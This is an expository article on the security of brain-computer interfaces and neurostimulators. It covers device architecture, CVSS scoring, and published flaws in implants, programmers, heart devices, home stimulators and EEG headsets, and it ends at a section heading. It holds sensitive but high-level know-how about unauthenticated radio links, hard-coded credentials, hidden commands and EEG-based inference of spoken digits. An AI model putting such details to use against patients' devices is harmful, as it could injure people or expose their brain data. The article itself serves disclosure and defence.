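# Securing brain-computer interfaces against capable automated attackers

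## What a neural device consists of and what an attacker could affect

Neurosecurity is the protection of devices that read or stimulate the nervous system against people who would misuse them. These include brain implants, nerve stimulators and brain-sensing headsets. Most contain a small computer and a radio and rely on other computers outside the body, so they share the common weaknesses of networked electronics, such as missing passwords, unencrypted radio traffic and old software. An attacker who gets into one may be able to read a person's brain signals, change a treatment, or disable a device the person relies on to move or speak. AI tools that find and exploit software flaws have made neurosecurity more urgent, because such attacks used to require a specialist with enough time to carry them out.

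The field dates from July 2009, when Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno, in *Neurosecurity* (2009), brought computer security to the attention of neurosurgeons. They defined neurosecurity as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of neural devices from malicious parties, to preserve the safety of a person's neural mechanisms, neural computation and free will. Next Nature's *the next hacking frontier your brain* (2009) credited the group with coining the word, but Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, quotes a December 2004 column in *CIO Magazine* in which Fred Hapgood used it for the then fanciful problem of worms and spam in networked brains. The 2009 paper added an academic treatment of devices that patients already had. Kohno said at the time that engineers looked after safety and reliability and ethicists looked after ethics, while few people asked how somebody might hijack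 a device. Research has grown since, but Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, still judge that it lags well behind the devices.

### The devices and their users

By far the most common implants are neurostimulators, which send electrical pulses or current to the brain or nerves as treatment. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), used mainly for Parkinson's disease and tremor, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and run a wire under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved DBS in 1997, and *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has helped more than 244,000 patients since then. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that surgeons have placed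 at least 300,000 devices, though one patient can have more than one over a lifetime.

Surgeons implant about 50,000 spinal cord stimulators worldwide each year to treat chronic pain, according to *Risk Factors Associated with Spinal Cord Stimulation Failure in Patients*. Vagus nerve stimulators stimulate a nerve in the neck, mainly to treat epilepsy and depression. LivaNova, which makes them, reports more than 175,000 patients treated. Regulators have approved devices of both types.

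Implants that record brain activity for a computer to use are much rarer. They serve mainly people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, produce speech or work a robotic hand. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 implanted participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with looser criteria that found 214. Numbers have since risen quickly in China. The Chinese trade outlet 脑机新声 (2026) reports in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* that about 120 people there have had an implant for over a month and still have it.

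One of these products is on the market. In March 2026 China's regulator approved Neuracle's NEO, which reads signals from just outside the brain's protective membrane and drives an air-powered glove for people with a spinal cord injury. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes a 32-case trial that supported the decision. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) reports that the first commercial operation followed on July 13. By mid-November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions. In the United States these implants remain experimental. Neuralink, which has more than 30 participants, received FDA permission in November 2026 to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application for approval. This permission does not approve the implant itself, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves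 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Brain implants increasingly both record and stimulate. According to Fleeting and colleagues, tens of thousands of patients have Medtronic's Percept, a deep brain stimulation (DBS) system that also records. "Brain-computer interface" (BCI) therefore covers any device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both, though some authors reserve the term for devices that record.

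Headsets need no surgery. Most record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical activity measurable at the scalp, for research, rehabilitation, games or meditation. Others stimulate the brain by passing a weak current or magnetic pulses through the skull. Regulators have approved some stimulating headsets as treatments for depression, while others are sold as wellness products with no medical claim. The number of users is uncertain because people who buy a headset online leave no hospital record. Clinical trials are easier to count. *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* lists 174 registered trials of EEG-based interfaces, of which 76 are complete, and stroke is the most common condition studied.

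Researchers can buy a headset, or obtain a used stimulator and its programmer, far more easily than they can get an implant that only a few dozen people have. A short list of known flaws in the newest implants may therefore mean only that few outsiders have examined one.

### The path of a signal

When a man who can no longer speak tries to say a word, an implant's electrodes pick up voltages from the part of his brain that controls the mouth and tongue. Implanted electrodes may sit in the brain tissue, on its surface, or inside a blood vessel, while a headset's electrodes rest on the scalp. The implant amplifies the voltages, turns them into numbers and transmits them. Firmware, the software stored in the device to run its hardware, controls these steps.

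The device sends the digitized brain signals over a radio link to a phone, a computer or a clinician programmer, which is the handheld unit, tablet or app medical staff use to read and change an implant's settings. In some implants and many headsets, the link is Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range standard also used by earphones and watches. Some research systems still use a cable through the skin. A decoder, usually a trained model, then converts the signals into text, a cursor movement or a command to a machine. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reduces this sequence to recording, decoding and execution by an external device. The maker's server is a further stage that matters for security, since it may store recordings, improve the decoder and distribute software updates.

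Stimulation commands travel the other way, from the clinician's programmer to the implant. The clinician chooses a current, a pulse width and a frequency, the programmer sends them by radio, and the implant delivers pulses with those settings until somebody changes them. The clinician can also do this remotely. In a randomized trial that Fleeting and colleagues describe, patients whose doctors programmed their DBS over the internet improved about 15 days sooner than patients who had to visit a clinic, with no increase in adverse events. Remote programming also means that a legitimate route to the settings now runs through a home network and a company's servers.

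Some implants adjust stimulation themselves, without a command from outside the body. Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), now commercially approved for Parkinson's disease, changes the strength of stimulation in response to the patient's brain signals. Each adjustment depends on the recorded signal and on rules that a clinician stored earlier, so an attacker who tampered with either could change the treatment.

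Bagley and colleagues draw this cycle as a straight line and treat every component and connection on it, including the brain, as a possible point of attack. They argue that familiar protections such as encryption transfer readily to the radio and server end but need more adaptation closer to the neural tissue. They also consider attacks before surgery, since somebody could alter a chip or its firmware during manufacture or shipping.

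### An example device

A hypothetical product lets us work through attacks and safeguards without singling out a maker. Its user is a woman who lost her speech and the use of one arm in a stroke. The implant records from the surface of her brain so that she can write and speak through a phone, and it stimulates the same region to help the arm recover. The combination is realistic. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander reports that a stroke patient used one CorTec implant for both movement therapy and computer control, which the company believes is a first.

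| Part of the example device | What it does | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | Records, stimulates, stores the current settings | Tablet and phone, by Bluetooth Low Energy |
| Clinician tablet | Reads recordings, changes stimulation, installs firmware | Implant and cloud server |
| Phone app | Runs the decoder, speaks the text aloud, lets the patient choose among programs her clinician has prepared | Implant and cloud server |
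| Cloud server | Stores recordings, retrains the decoder, distributes updates, relays remote programming sessions | Tablet and phone |

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harms by which of these properties an attack violates. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. For the woman with the example device, the data include her diagnosis, her stimulation settings, everything she writes and the raw recordings. Raw recordings can reveal more than she meant to share. *App Stores for the Brain* (2018) treats this as a side channel, a leak of private information through signals collected for another purpose, and proposes a tool to block it. The exposure also grows with time. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans archived for unrelated reasons, and conclude that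 a stolen recording should be treated as readable by both present and future decoders.

Integrity means that nobody can alter data, settings or software without permission. The most obvious breach is a change to stimulation, which could at the least make a treatment useless or unpleasant. A corrupted decoder could also make the phone speak words the woman never intended, and false readings on the tablet could lead a clinician to choose the wrong settings. Patients might make unauthorized changes themselves. In 2009, coverage in Next Nature raised the possibility that they would turn up their own stimulation for pleasure or pain relief.

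Availability means that the device works when its user needs it. An outage is often the least serious of these harms in office computing, but it may be the most serious for some implant users. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyzes the body, who has used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time with it. If the implant stopped working, he would lose much of his conversation and his job. Tu's list of reported safety problems with implanted BCIs includes the loss, without any attacker, of functions that participants may depend on. Ethicists have studied the same loss, which they call a deprivation harm, in cases where a trial ends and nobody maintains the implant. Fleeting and colleagues note that the original condition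 is likely to return in full. An attacker could deliberately cause the same loss that users suffer when a manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops maintaining their implants.

The properties fail separately, and the damage depends on which part is attacked. If ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, took down the example device's server, the woman could keep speaking for a while, because the decoder runs on her phone. If it locked the phone, her speech would stop while stimulation continued. If it locked the clinic's tablets, speech and stimulation would both continue, but nobody could correct a setting that had begun to cause side effects.

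### How a flaw becomes public

Most published flaws are found by researchers, who report them privately to the product's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a remedy, often with a government agency as coordinator. In the United States, this is usually the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which then issues a public notice called an advisory. The advisory lists the affected products and versions, the type of flaw, its possible consequences and what users should do. Some makers find and report flaws themselves. Some researchers publish without an agreed remedy, typically after a maker has failed to respond.

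Each flaw receives an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of known flaws. The identifier, made up of "CVE", a year and a serial number, lets hospitals, makers and researchers confirm that they mean the same defect, but it doesn't indicate how serious the defect is. Advisories cover only flaws that somebody found and chose to report, so a product with no advisories may be well built or may not have been examined.

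Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. In version 3.1, which many advisories use, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.
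- Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction. Each factor is larger when the attack is easier.

If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose the example implant had no authentication, so it accepted new settings from anyone without checking that the sender was allowed to change them. The damage to integrity and availability would be high and confidentiality would be unaffected, which gives an impact of 5.18. The attacker would need no special conditions, no account and no action by the patient, so the score would then depend on the kind of access.

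| Access | Where the attacker must be | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Anywhere, typically across the internet | 3.89 | 9.1, critical |
| Adjacent | Within radio range or on the same local network | 2.84 | 8.1, high |
| Local | Already able to run software or log in on the device | 2.52 | 7.7, high |
| Physical | Touching or handling the device | 0.91 | 6.1, medium |

Most flaws in an implant's radio link are classed as "adjacent". This label can be too reassuring because it describes only the last step of an attack, and a patient's own phone is within radio range all day and also connected to the internet. The need for "physical" access is a real obstacle for an implant under the skin but a much smaller one for a programmer in an unlocked clinic room. Version 4.0 of the scoring system, published in 2023, keeps these access categories but replaces the formula with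 a lookup method, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

The base score also gives the three properties equal weight. An adjacent flaw that only exposed recordings and one that only silenced the woman's speech would both score 6.5, a medium rating, if the damage to the affected property was high. Clinical consequences therefore need a separate judgment. The attacker's ability does too, because "complexity" in the formula refers to conditions outside the attacker's control, such as having to wait for a particular moment, not skill. A flaw that took an expert months to exploit in 2020 keeps the same base score even if an AI tool can later exploit it in an afternoon.

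## Published flaws in implanted stimulators and their programmers

### The radio link to the implant

The best-documented flaw in a neurostimulator is a radio link that had no way to check who was sending commands. *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin, Singelée et al., 2018) reports that a widely used model from a leading manufacturer exchanged messages with its clinician programmer without encryption or authentication. With inexpensive equipment, the KU Leuven team could read data from the implant and change its settings without using the programmer.

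An attacker who gained control of a stimulator's settings could raise the voltage reaching a patient's brain. Elektor Magazine's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) quotes the researchers' warning that this could stop the patient from speaking or moving, damage the brain permanently or endanger life. The researchers showed experimentally that they could control the settings, but they inferred the clinical harm from what those settings do.

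Distance limits the threat. *Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices*, a KU Leuven doctoral thesis that includes the neurostimulator work, describes the neurostimulator's link as short-range. Heart defibrillators can be reached from farther away. *On the (in)security of the Latest Generation Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* gives a range of two to five meters for the model it examined. Requiring someone to be close to the patient can fail as a safeguard, however, and the thesis also reports ways to bypass a defibrillator activation step that should have required someone right beside the patient.

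The link's other protection was that the maker had never published the protocol. The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) notes that having a programmer to study sped up the team's work, though the researchers argued that an attacker without one would still succeed, but more slowly. They urged makers to replace closed designs with open ones that outsiders have thoroughly evaluated.

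The researchers withheld the names of the maker and model to discourage copycats, so outsiders cannot match the finding to a CVE, a severity score or a patch. Clinics also cannot tell whether their patients have the affected model. The CVSS formula gives 8.8 (high) if a scorer rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high and treats the link as adjacent, but 6.8 (medium) if the scorer decides that such a short range amounts to physical access. The team's proposed remedy, a secret key passed through contact with the patient's skin, needs small hardware changes and so would mainly help future devices.

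How common such links are is harder to say. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 comparison in which seven devices lacked encryption, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink. The paper describes the seven as leading products on the market, but several were research designs. The comparison only listed the functions each design supported, without testing whether anyone could break in, and it is too old to show what current models do.

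### Programmers and clinic software

A flaw in a clinician programmer may affect more patients than a flaw in one implant, because a single programmer can change the settings of many patients' implants. Medtronic's N'Vision, a handheld programmer for neurostimulators and drug pumps, ran its software from a removable memory card. CISA's *Medtronic N'Vision Clinician Programmer (Update A)* (2018) describes two flaws reported by Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts of the security firm Whitescope. The card stored patients' personal and health information without encryption (CVSS severity score 4.6 out of 10), and a person who altered the card could make the programmer run unauthorized software (6.3).

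Both flaws required physical access to the card, which kept their severity scores down. CISA rated the possible damage from the second flaw as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The original notice of May 2018 covered only the exposed patient data, and the update reported the more serious flaw.

Medtronic (2018) pointed out that the N'Vision programmer had no network, Wi-Fi, USB or Bluetooth connection, so an attacker would have to tamper with the card unnoticed inside a clinic. Instead of issuing a software fix, the company told clinics to guard the cards, accept them only from Medtronic, and return or destroy old ones. This made physical custody the main defense, but it had already failed at least once. The researcher who reported the flaws had acquired a programmer, even though Medtronic lends them to physicians and forbids their sale.

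Medtronic reported a flaw in its Micro Clinician and InterStim X apps, which clinicians use to program nerve stimulators for bladder and bowel control. CISA's *Medtronic Micro Clinician and InterStim Apps* explains that under certain reset conditions, the clinic's password could revert to a default. Someone holding the programmer could then take over the clinician app, which controls more of the therapy than the patient's app does. The flaw had a severity score of 6.4, and an app update fixing it has been available since February 23, 2023.

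An intruder with the clinician app open could not move settings outside the programmer's established range, but could still choose a setting that was wrong for the patient. A stimulation limit of this kind does little to lower the severity score, and CISA still rated the damage to integrity and availability as high.

Other weaknesses come from how clinics use the equipment. In October 2018, the security company Kaspersky Lab and the University of Oxford's Functional Neurosurgery Group published a review of deep brain stimulators and their supporting systems (Kaspersky Lab, 2018). They reported one serious flaw and several misconfigurations in an online management platform popular with surgical teams, which could have exposed sensitive data and treatment procedures. They also found that some devices running patient-critical software still had default passwords, and that staff had browsed the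 internet or installed extra apps on some of them. The newest stimulators reviewed came with software for ordinary tablets and phones connected by Bluetooth. If a clinic uses such a tablet to browse the internet, it loses the isolation that Medtronic relied on for the N'Vision.

The review also describes a conflict between security and emergency access that better habits would not remove. An emergency doctor may need to control the implant of a patient who is far from home. Kaspersky Lab's *Hackers attacking your memories* concludes that implants therefore need a software "backdoor" and that any password must be one that clinicians widely know. The Leuven team also treated emergency access as a requirement but thought a design could balance it against security.

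Kaspersky's findings mix problems the researchers found with risks they thought possible. For example, the researchers warned that insecure data transfer could let an attacker tamper with the implants of whole groups of patients, but the published summaries describe no test of this. The summaries also name no product and give no severity scores. The researchers acknowledged that neurostimulators are hard to test in practice, and recommended security education for clinical teams and patients to remedy many of the weaknesses.

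### Heart implants as the closest precedent

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators are built much like neurostimulators, with a sealed pulse generator, a radio and an external programmer. Many also communicate with a monitor in the patient's home. The flaws described here show what can go wrong with this design and how long repairs take, but they do not carry over to any particular brain implant.

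The most serious case is Conexus, the radio protocol in many Medtronic defibrillators. CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* credits Peter Morgan of Clever Security and researchers from Leuven and Birmingham, three of whom had worked on the neurostimulator study. Like the link in that study, Conexus had no authentication or encryption. An attacker within radio range could read and change the implant's memory, and so affect how it worked.

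Conexus's missing authentication scored 9.3 and its missing encryption scored 6.5. The 9.3 is higher than the example implant's 8.1 for the same flaw because CISA judged that the effects in Conexus spread beyond the vulnerable component.

Medtronic (2019) described several obstacles to an attack. The radio's typical range did not exceed 6 meters. In a clinic, a health professional in the same room had to activate the radio, and elsewhere it was on only for limited periods that an outsider would struggle to predict. Medtronic added that causing harm would take detailed knowledge of medical devices, wireless telemetry and electrophysiology. Better tools would most directly weaken this last obstacle, because it is the only one that depends on the attacker's expertise.

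After the March 2019 notice, Medtronic released patches in stages from January 2020 to June 2021, and patients' devices received them at clinic visits. Medtronic called its 2021 release a final update for a subset of devices, but no patch is listed for some families, including Concerto, Secura and Virtuoso.

Heart-device programmers have also had flaws. In 2018 Medtronic had to correct the internet connection that two of its models used to download software. *FDA warns of cyber vulnerability*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that an unauthorized person could have changed the programmer's functions, or the implant itself during surgery. The N'Vision avoided this exposure because it had no internet connection, but its updates had to arrive on physical cards.

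CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* of July 2025 describes three flaws in a home monitor that sends data from a heart implant to the patient's clinic. Ethan Morchy of Somerset Recon and the independent researcher Carl Mann found them. The monitor stored files without encryption and had a built-in account with an empty password, though exploiting either flaw required physical access. It also ran an internal service that handled untrusted data unsafely, so an attacker who already had local access could crash the service or gain further privileges.

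The scores ranged from 6.5 to 6.8 under CVSS version 3.1. Under version 4.0, the storage and password flaws each scored 7.0, which raised their severity rating from medium to high.

Medtronic began sending automatic updates to the monitors in June 2025. In a bulletin revised on May 7, 2026, Medtronic (2025) announced the final updates and added three more CVEs. One concerns an internal port that gives a person with physical access a login prompt, and Lutra Security's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor Hardware Debug Port* (2026) lists it at 6.8. Another concerns stored credentials that an attacker could recover and use to alter encrypted data, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4397* (2026) also lists it at 6.8. CISA recorded no exploitation of the credential flaw and classed it as not automatable, according to CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-4397* (2026). The third has an identifier from 2018, about eight years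 before the final updates.

Medtronic maintains that none of these flaws could directly harm a patient. The monitor's automatic updates also reached homes without the clinic visit that the Conexus patches required.

The most recent pacemaker case resembles the Leuven findings. Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, master's students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, examined a Biotronik pacemaker that had once been implanted in the security researcher Marie Moe. In *Hacket pacemaker*, Jørgenrud (2026) reports that they got around restrictions in the manufacturer's software and gained control of the pacemaker's firmware. In *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*, Laskov (2026) adds that the device did not authenticate changes to its settings or firmware, and that the team demonstrated attacks at close range. Limits in the programmer's software offer little protection if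 the implant accepts new firmware from anyone.

### Break-ins at device makers

Attackers can also steal data from a device maker without access to a device. In April 2026 an intruder entered some of Medtronic's corporate computer systems. According to Medtronic's *Notice of Data Breach*, the unauthorized access lasted from April 13 to April 19, even though the company noticed unusual activity on April 15. The HIPAA Journal's *Medtronic Notifies 3.8M Individuals About April 2026 Cyberattack* reports that a group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and said it had taken more than 9 million records.

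Medtronic (2026) said in April, and again in June, that it had found no effect on its products or on patient safety. It said that its corporate systems, products and manufacturing use separate networks, and that hospitals run their own. This is the company's own account of an investigation it conducted with outside experts. The MyCareLink bulletin of May 2026 came out less than two weeks after the first disclosure, and Medtronic added a note that the two were unrelated.

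LivaNova, which makes vagus nerve stimulators, had a similar break-in around October 26, 2023, and discovered it more than three weeks later. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, diagnoses, treatments, physicians' names and device serial numbers, according to LivaNova's *Cybersecurity Notice* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that 129,219 people were affected and that the LockBit ransomware gang had claimed responsibility. Such records can reveal that a person has an implant and who treats them, which is a serious loss of privacy, but the records alone do not give anyone control of the implant.

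### Evidence of attacks on patients

Researchers or the maker found every flaw in the table below. None came to light because somebody had attacked a patient.

| Device | Found by | Access needed | What it allowed | CVSS v3 score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed neurostimulator, 2018 | Marin and colleagues | Short-range radio | Reading data, changing treatment | None public | None public |
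| N'Vision programmer, 2018 | Rios and Butts | Physical, to the card | Reading patient data, running altered software | 4.6 and 6.3 | Handling advice only |
| Micro Clinician and InterStim X apps, 2023 | Medtronic | Physical, to the programmer | Changing therapy within the established range | 6.4 | App update |
| Surgical teams' online platform, 2018 | Kaspersky Lab and Oxford | Online | Reading sensitive data and treatment procedures | None public | None public |
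| Heart: Conexus protocol, 2019 | Morgan, Leuven and Birmingham researchers | Radio, typically up to 6 m | Reading and changing implant memory | 9.3 and 6.5 | Patches for some models |
| Heart: MyCareLink monitor, 2025–2026 | Morchy and Mann | Physical or local | Reading data, altering the monitor | 6.5 to 6.8 | Automatic updates |
| Heart: Biotronik pacemaker, 2026 | Alinejad, Karlsen and Moe | Close proximity | Changing settings and firmware | None public | None public |

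There is no publicly confirmed case of malicious tampering with a patient's neural implant. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, called an attack on a deep brain stimulator "currently hypothetical", and Kaspersky knew of none when it published its review the same year. The CISA notices on the N'Vision and on the two apps list no known public exploits. The heart devices have no confirmed victims either. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* records no reports of harm from Conexus, and Medtronic has observed no malicious use of the MyCareLink flaws.

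*Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites the US health department's finding that data on hospital incidents do not show that device flaws are commonly exploited. But such data would probably miss an attack on one patient at home.

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people are in a position to notice one. In *Embodied Vulnerabilities*, a talk about her own pacemaker, Moe (2020) described medical devices as black boxes without security testing or monitoring. She also described a data error in the pacemaker, so an unexplained change in an implant's memory doesn't prove an attack. An investigator would need a reliable record of who connected and what they changed, which an implant can't provide if it can't identify who connected.

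Symptoms are a poor substitute for such a record. *Transcending the brain* warns that in stimulators that adjust themselves, the effects of tampering may be hard to tell from ordinary side effects. Tu finds that long-term surveillance of the newest implants is incomplete and that data from removed devices are limited, so even examining a device after removal may not show what happened.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Pugh and colleagues distinguish "blind" attacks, such as switching off a stimulator or overstimulating the brain, from "targeted" ones that use knowledge of a particular patient. Clinicians would probably notice if many patients lost their treatment at once, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened. But a small change that made one person's Parkinson's symptoms worse could be mistaken for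 progression of the disease or a poor setting, and someone who only listened to an unencrypted link would leave no trace in the implant.

Medtronic checks Conexus devices for unusual activity, so its reports of no attacks are somewhat more informative than a lack of reports about a product that nobody monitors. In 2018, Kaspersky gave another explanation for the lack of attacks, that few people had neurostimulators and many of the devices were in controlled research settings. That explanation is weaker now that deep brain stimulation is widely used.

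## Published flaws in headsets and home stimulators

### Two stimulators with undisclosed access

In August 2026 CISA published advisories on two home stimulators that don't require surgery. Each had an undocumented means of control over Bluetooth Low Energy that let someone nearby change the electrical output and bypass the device's safety limits. A.C. Buglione reported both flaws.

FDA has approved Flow Neuroscience's FL-100, a headset that passes a weak current through the scalp, for treating depression at home. CISA's advisory of August 13, reproduced in Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100*, describes a hard-coded credential (a password or key built into the product) that was identical in every unit. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew it could bypass the headset's authentication, change the stimulation and override the safety limits. The advisory also covers FL-100 units that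 carry the name Halo Neuroscience.

The flaw, CVE-2026-18164, scored 8.1 under CVSS version 3.1. The example implant's lack of authentication got the same score from the same inputs, so the FL-100's credential did not lower its score. That is reasonable, because anyone who discovered the credential once could use it on every headset.

CISA describes the flaw as "not exploitable remotely", which could mislead a patient. The phrase means an attacker can't reach the headset over the internet, but the attack is still wireless and could come from the next room or possibly the next apartment.

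It is unclear how badly an attacker could hurt someone. Too much current through the scalp can burn the skin, but the advisory does not give the strongest current an attacker could produce or state whether any limit in the headset's circuits would still hold. Medtronic's Micro Clinician app, by contrast, limited even an intruder to its established range.

Flow fixed the flaw with a firmware update, which users install through the company's app. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026) dates the fix to July 2026, so owners who updated promptly were protected before the flaw became public. Flow does not appear to have commented publicly. Some of the advice about the flaw is of little use to patients. CISA's advisory includes its standard recommendations for industrial systems, such as firewalls and virtual private networks, which don't protect a headset's Bluetooth link. OffSeq's page also includes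 an AI-generated note that no official remedy is documented, although the fix is listed higher on the same page.

The official records differ even on what kind of damage the flaw does. NVD's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates the damage to confidentiality as high and to integrity as none. The advisory rates confidentiality as none and integrity as high, which fits a flaw that changes stimulation and exposes no data. Both versions score 7.2 under CVSS version 4.0, so comparing the scores would not reveal the error. A hospital that searched the database for flaws threatening integrity could therefore miss this one.

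Pulsetto's neck-worn stimulator targets the vagus nerve through the skin. Its firmware accepts several commands that the companion app never sends, according to Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026). The commands need no authentication or encryption and work whenever the device is switched on. An attacker could use them to disable electrical safety mechanisms or change other output settings, according to CISA's advisory of August 11, as summarized in the Bluetooth newsletter issue *Channel Sounding lands in a $29 tracker* (Novel Bits, 2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-18844, has the same scores as the FL-100's, 8.1 and 7.2.

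Engineers sometimes add commands like these for factory testing and forget to remove them, but nobody has published why these commands exist. The app never sends them, so a tester who only watched the app's traffic would not have found them.

Pulsetto has not responded to CISA's requests to work on a remedy, and the flaw affects every version of the product. CISA suggested only that owners contact the company. When Qardio, another maker of Bluetooth health devices, also failed to respond, CISA gave more practical advice, telling users to disable Bluetooth when they weren't using it and to avoid using the device in public. Switching off the stimulator between sessions would protect a Pulsetto owner, but turning off Bluetooth on the phone probably would not, since the stimulator accepts the hidden commands without the app.

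CISA knew of no attacks using either flaw when it published the advisories. OffSeq had found no sign of attacks on the FL-100 by mid-November, and it lists a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days, estimated with a standard statistical model. This is weak reassurance for people who use the headset at home, because sensors that watch internet traffic would not detect a Bluetooth attack there.

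### Headsets that record brain activity

A flaw in a recording headset is less likely to injure anyone, but it can expose brain data without the wearer noticing. The Mendi headset shines near-infrared light into the forehead to measure blood flow at the front of the brain, and shows wearers their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. drewbug (2026) reported in *Mendi Innovation AB Mendi V4 Cleartext Transmission of Sensitive Information* that version 4 of the headset transmits these data with no encryption at any layer. Anyone within Bluetooth range can record the signals and watch the wearer's brain activity in real time, without pairing with the headset or leaving a trace on it. Mendi did not respond to the report, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-2671 Detail* (2026).

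The Mendi flaw scored only 3.1 under CVSS version 3, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2671* (2026) records, and 2.3 under version 4.0. Part of the gap between 3.1 and the stimulators' 8.1 is justified, because the flaw doesn't let anyone change what the headset does. The rest comes from two debatable judgments by VulDB, the vulnerability database that scored the flaw. VulDB rated the attack's complexity as high, although drewbug describes passive listening with widely available equipment, and rated the damage to confidentiality as low. The version 3.1 formula would give 4.3 if the complexity were low, and 6.5 if the damage to confidentiality were also high.

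Weaknesses of this kind are common in consumer headsets. In *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Tarkhani, Qendro and colleagues (2022) examined products from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI as whole systems, from the sensor and its radio link to the phone software and the trained model that interprets the signals. By attacking real devices, the Cambridge-led team found more than 300 vulnerabilities across six main routes of attack. At worst, a remote attacker could take control of a machine the wearer was operating with the headset. The team also proposed a defense that tracks where brain data go inside the system.

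The figure of 300 doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious, or how many were in the headsets themselves rather than the software around them. The kinds of flaw are more informative. Madhavapeddy (2026), a coauthor of the study, looks back on it in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* and introduces a follow-up that also covers attacks on decoders. The conventional weaknesses he lists include unencrypted radio links, missing authentication and model files that any program on the machine can read. Some developer kits, which other companies use to build apps for a headset, also handle memory unsafely, so malformed data can corrupt a running program. Madhavapeddy notes that he was chasing memory errors like these more than twenty years ago.

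Headset makers had public warnings well before 2022. IOActive's *Brain Waves Technologies* (2016) reported a lack of encryption and authentication in EEG recording equipment. According to *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026), Xiao and colleagues later took apart the software of NeuroSky's products and found that a nearby attacker could steal brain signals from every application in the company's store.

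*BrainPhone* also measures what somebody could learn from stolen signals. Twenty people wore a 14-electrode Emotiv headset while they spoke and listened to digits, in 22,000 trials. From the EEG alone, models identified the spoken digit 88% of the time and the heard digit 86% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The models worked best with four electrodes at the left front of the head, and a single electrode still gave 72% accuracy, so a cheap headset with few electrodes is not much safer than a better one. The same signals also identified the wearer among the twenty people 91% of the time.

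These figures overstate how often a thief would get a whole PIN. Four digits in a row, each with an 88% chance, would all be right about 60% of the time if the errors were independent. In continuous recordings, the software also had to find the moments of speech, and it found 77% of them. If each digit were a separate utterance, that would reduce the success rate to about 21%. The thief would also first need a short prompted recording from the wearer, which a malicious app could present as part of its setup. Electrodes at the front of the head also pick up muscle activity during speech, so some of the result for spoken digits may not come from the brain. Muscle activity from speaking wouldn't explain the result for heard digits, and a thief could use either kind of signal.

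The *BrainPhone* attack requires no flaw in the headset or its radio link. Once a person has paired a headset with a phone, an app can receive the raw EEG with no further permission prompt and no indicator like the one phones show when the microphone is on. Encrypting the radio link would fix the problem in the Mendi headset but would not stop this attack, because the app is an approved recipient of the data. The attacker also doesn't need to be near the wearer. The digit results probably do not extend to the Mendi, because it measures blood flow, which lags brain activity by several seconds, so the signals from successive spoken digits would blur together.

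### A sleep mask that exposed its users through a server

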